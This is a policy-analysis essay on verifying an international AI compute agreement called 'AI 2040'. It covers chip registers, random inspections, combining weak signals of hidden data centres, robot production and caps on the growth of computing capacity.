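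The plan would make AI more capable mainly by adding chips, and would hold back better algorithms because, unlike chips, they spread to covert projects. This would slow the problem but might not stop it. One reader asked what would prevent a covert project from discovering on its own the algorithms that everyone else had agreed to avoid. A register of chips would not directly prevent this, since discovering a good algorithm may not take many chips.

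In the discussion of *AI 2040*, another reader expects researchers to find, and probably publish, a learning method so efficient that a superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. The reader would restrict publication and place Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories. One reply was that both governments would then know about the method and could each use it secretly. Another was that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power, so a small hidden project would miss most of it. The plan's argument holds up fairly well if that figure is roughly right, but not if it is badly wrong, because tracking chips would then miss small projects that could succeed.

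A further objection concerns the absolute amount of computing power. One reader assumes that running a human brain takes about a thousand trillion operations a second, roughly what one H100 provides, so 1.5 million H100-equivalents could run at least 1.5 million simulated brains. This requires the project to have software as efficient as a brain, which is a large assumption. But the reader is right that falling behind is reassuring only if the danger depends on relative power. Alexander accepts a version of this point. He writes that once university-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, such deals become impossible because anyone could be hiding a few machines. He thinks a register would help for a few decades at most.

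### Inspectors have to multiply too

Inspectors who can't visit every site can pick sites at random. Suppose a country has 1,000 declared sites, one of which is breaking the rules, and inspectors visit 100 different sites each year. They have a 10 percent chance of visiting the offending site in the first year. If the number of sites grows 40 percent a year, there are 5,378 after five years, and 100 visits a year cover 1.9 percent of them. The table's fourth column assumes that growth and inspections continue indefinitely.

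| Yearly growth in sites | Sites after five years | Share that 100 visits cover | Chance that inspectors ever visit the offending site | Yearly visits needed to keep covering 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10% | 100% | 100 |
| 3% | 1,159 | 8.6% | 97% | 116 |
| 30% | 3,713 | 2.7% | 36% | 371 |
| 40% | 5,378 | 1.9% | 30% | 538 |
| 100% | 32,000 | 0.3% | 19% | 3,200 |

At 40 percent growth, inspectors who don't find the site in the first few years will probably never find it. The same was true of a statistical detector when the buildup had a fixed size, because each new reading added less evidence than the last.

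If violators increase in proportion to sites, however, the chance of reaching at least one barely changes. With 10 violators among 1,000 sites, 100 visits have about a 65 percent chance of reaching at least one. With 54 among 5,378, the chance is 64 percent. Inspectors making a fixed number of visits can therefore keep detecting widespread cheating in an economy of any size, but they become less likely to find a single dangerous site as the number of sites grows.

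A richer economy can pay for more inspectors, but they take time to train. If output and the number of sites both grow by 40 percent a year, an inspection budget that stays a constant share of output will grow as fast as the number of sites. If training takes two years and nobody retires, an inspection service growing at that rate needs 96 trainees for every 100 working inspectors, compared with six at 3 percent growth. Wages would probably rise as well, because the economy would be growing much faster than the population.

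Sensors are a better answer because factories can produce them as fast as everything else. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with someone who helped write the plan, report that verification equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt for computing equipment, that is $38 million to $380 million per gigawatt. Spending on monitoring would rise automatically with construction.

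People or AI systems still have to examine the alerts, and false alarms increase with the number of sites, as they do in satellite searches. AI systems could probably handle most alerts, but each government would have to trust them. Scher and Thiergart think a mutually trusted AI inspector would be very useful, though it would require favourable developments in the technology. The reply about wealth therefore seems largely right for declared sites, but wealth does much less to help find undeclared ones, where nobody has installed a sensor.

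### Combining weak signals

Evidence of an undeclared site will often consist of several weak signals, such as unexplained electricity use, a missing shipment or a report from an employee. The standard way to combine them is to give each signal a likelihood ratio, the chance of seeing it if there is a hidden site divided by the chance of seeing it if there isn't. If the signals are independent in both cases, the ratios multiply:

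odds after the signals = odds before × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3.

Suppose one region in a hundred contains a hidden site, so the odds are 1 to 99. Each of three signals appears in 50 percent of regions with a site and 10 percent of regions without one, so finding a signal multiplies the odds by 5. A region with only one of the three has about a 1.5 percent chance of containing a site, because the absence of the other two is evidence against a site there. A region with all three has odds of 125 to 99, or a 56 percent chance, which is a good reason to investigate.

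The calculation fails if the signals have a common cause. Suppose one region in ten is booming, whether or not it has a hidden site, and every boom strains the power supply, delays shipping paperwork and starts rumours about what the new buildings are for. If nothing else causes these signals in ordinary regions, each one still appears in 10 percent of them. But all three now appear together in 10 percent of ordinary regions, instead of the 0.1 percent expected if the signals were independent.

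If each signal still appears in half of the regions with a hidden site, and the signals are independent outside booms, all three now appear together in about 18 percent of those regions. The combined ratio is therefore 1.8 instead of 125, and the chance of a hidden site is under 2 percent. An analyst who overlooked the boom would put it at 56 percent.

The analyst could correct for this by separating booming regions from the rest. In this example, even one signal would be conclusive in a quiet region, where nothing else causes it, but the signals would be useless in booming regions, which all have them. During explosive growth, most regions would be booming, so analysts would need evidence that a boom alone wouldn't produce. A chip whose serial number is missing from the register is better evidence than high electricity use, and so is testimony from someone who has worked at the site, though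 a rumour is not.

### Robots, and limits on growth

Registers may not extend easily to the rest of an automated economy. Larsen points out that regulators can compare AI chips by how many operations they perform per second, but there is no natural measure of a robot's performance. A register could count robots, but it would count a warehouse trolley the same as a machine that builds other machines, and recording their weight instead would be no better. If new software let every robot do twice as much work, capacity would double without any change in the register.

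Robots also lack the narrow supply chain that makes chips easy to follow, because many other products use the same motors, gears and batteries. If robots can build more robots, the number of possible factories grows with the economy, and auditors can't rely on monitoring just a few sites. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, finds that verification could work for some AI activities but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons.

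AI 2040 therefore proposes to limit growth itself. Under a cap-and-trade system, governments would cap the total amount of new computing capacity and let companies trade permits to build it. According to Rodriguez and Cox, this would hold growth to one doubling a year. The plan would also limit robot production, but Larsen says the group has not yet found a good way to define that limit.

The economy would still grow very fast under these limits. A reader of the launch post for *AI 2040* quotes a footnote in which world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or about 70 percent a year, despite "severe limits on AI progress and robot production". If the number of sites doubled every year, as the cap would allow, 100 random visits would cover only 0.3 percent of them after five years.

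A cap would make growth more predictable for observers. Uncertainty about the growth rate hampers anomaly detection more than fast growth does. Suppose the permits allow capacity to double in a year, and companies use between 90 and 100 percent of them. After a year, capacity will be between 1.9 and 2 times its original level, a range of about 5 percent, which records of permit sales could narrow further. Without a cap, if growth could be between 30 and 50 percent, the range would be about 15 percent.

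The plan would also confine AI-assisted growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor closely. Alexander's reason is partly the balance of power. If the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent, the ratio of the American economy to China's would grow ninefold in ten years. The zones would also help observers. If the economy outside them still grew by only a few percent a year, ordinary methods would reveal an unusual factory there, and inspectors could concentrate on the zones. This would work less well if the zones exported so many cheap robots and machines that growth sped up everywhere else.

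Governments might not keep such limits for long. Larsen expects industry to exert tens of trillions of dollars' worth of pressure against regulation. Alexander notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, though the START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted for decades. Tom Davidson, one of the researchers behind the robot-doubling estimates, has criticised the plan because it would build up "dry tinder", a huge stock of chips whose owners could quickly turn them to dangerous research if the agreement collapsed.

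Larsen suggests that a version of the plan could address this by limiting computing power much more tightly, which he thinks would also be easier to enforce. Inspectors would have fewer chips and sites to check. But a hidden cluster of any given size would be a larger share of the world's total, and so a greater threat to everyone who had kept to the limit.
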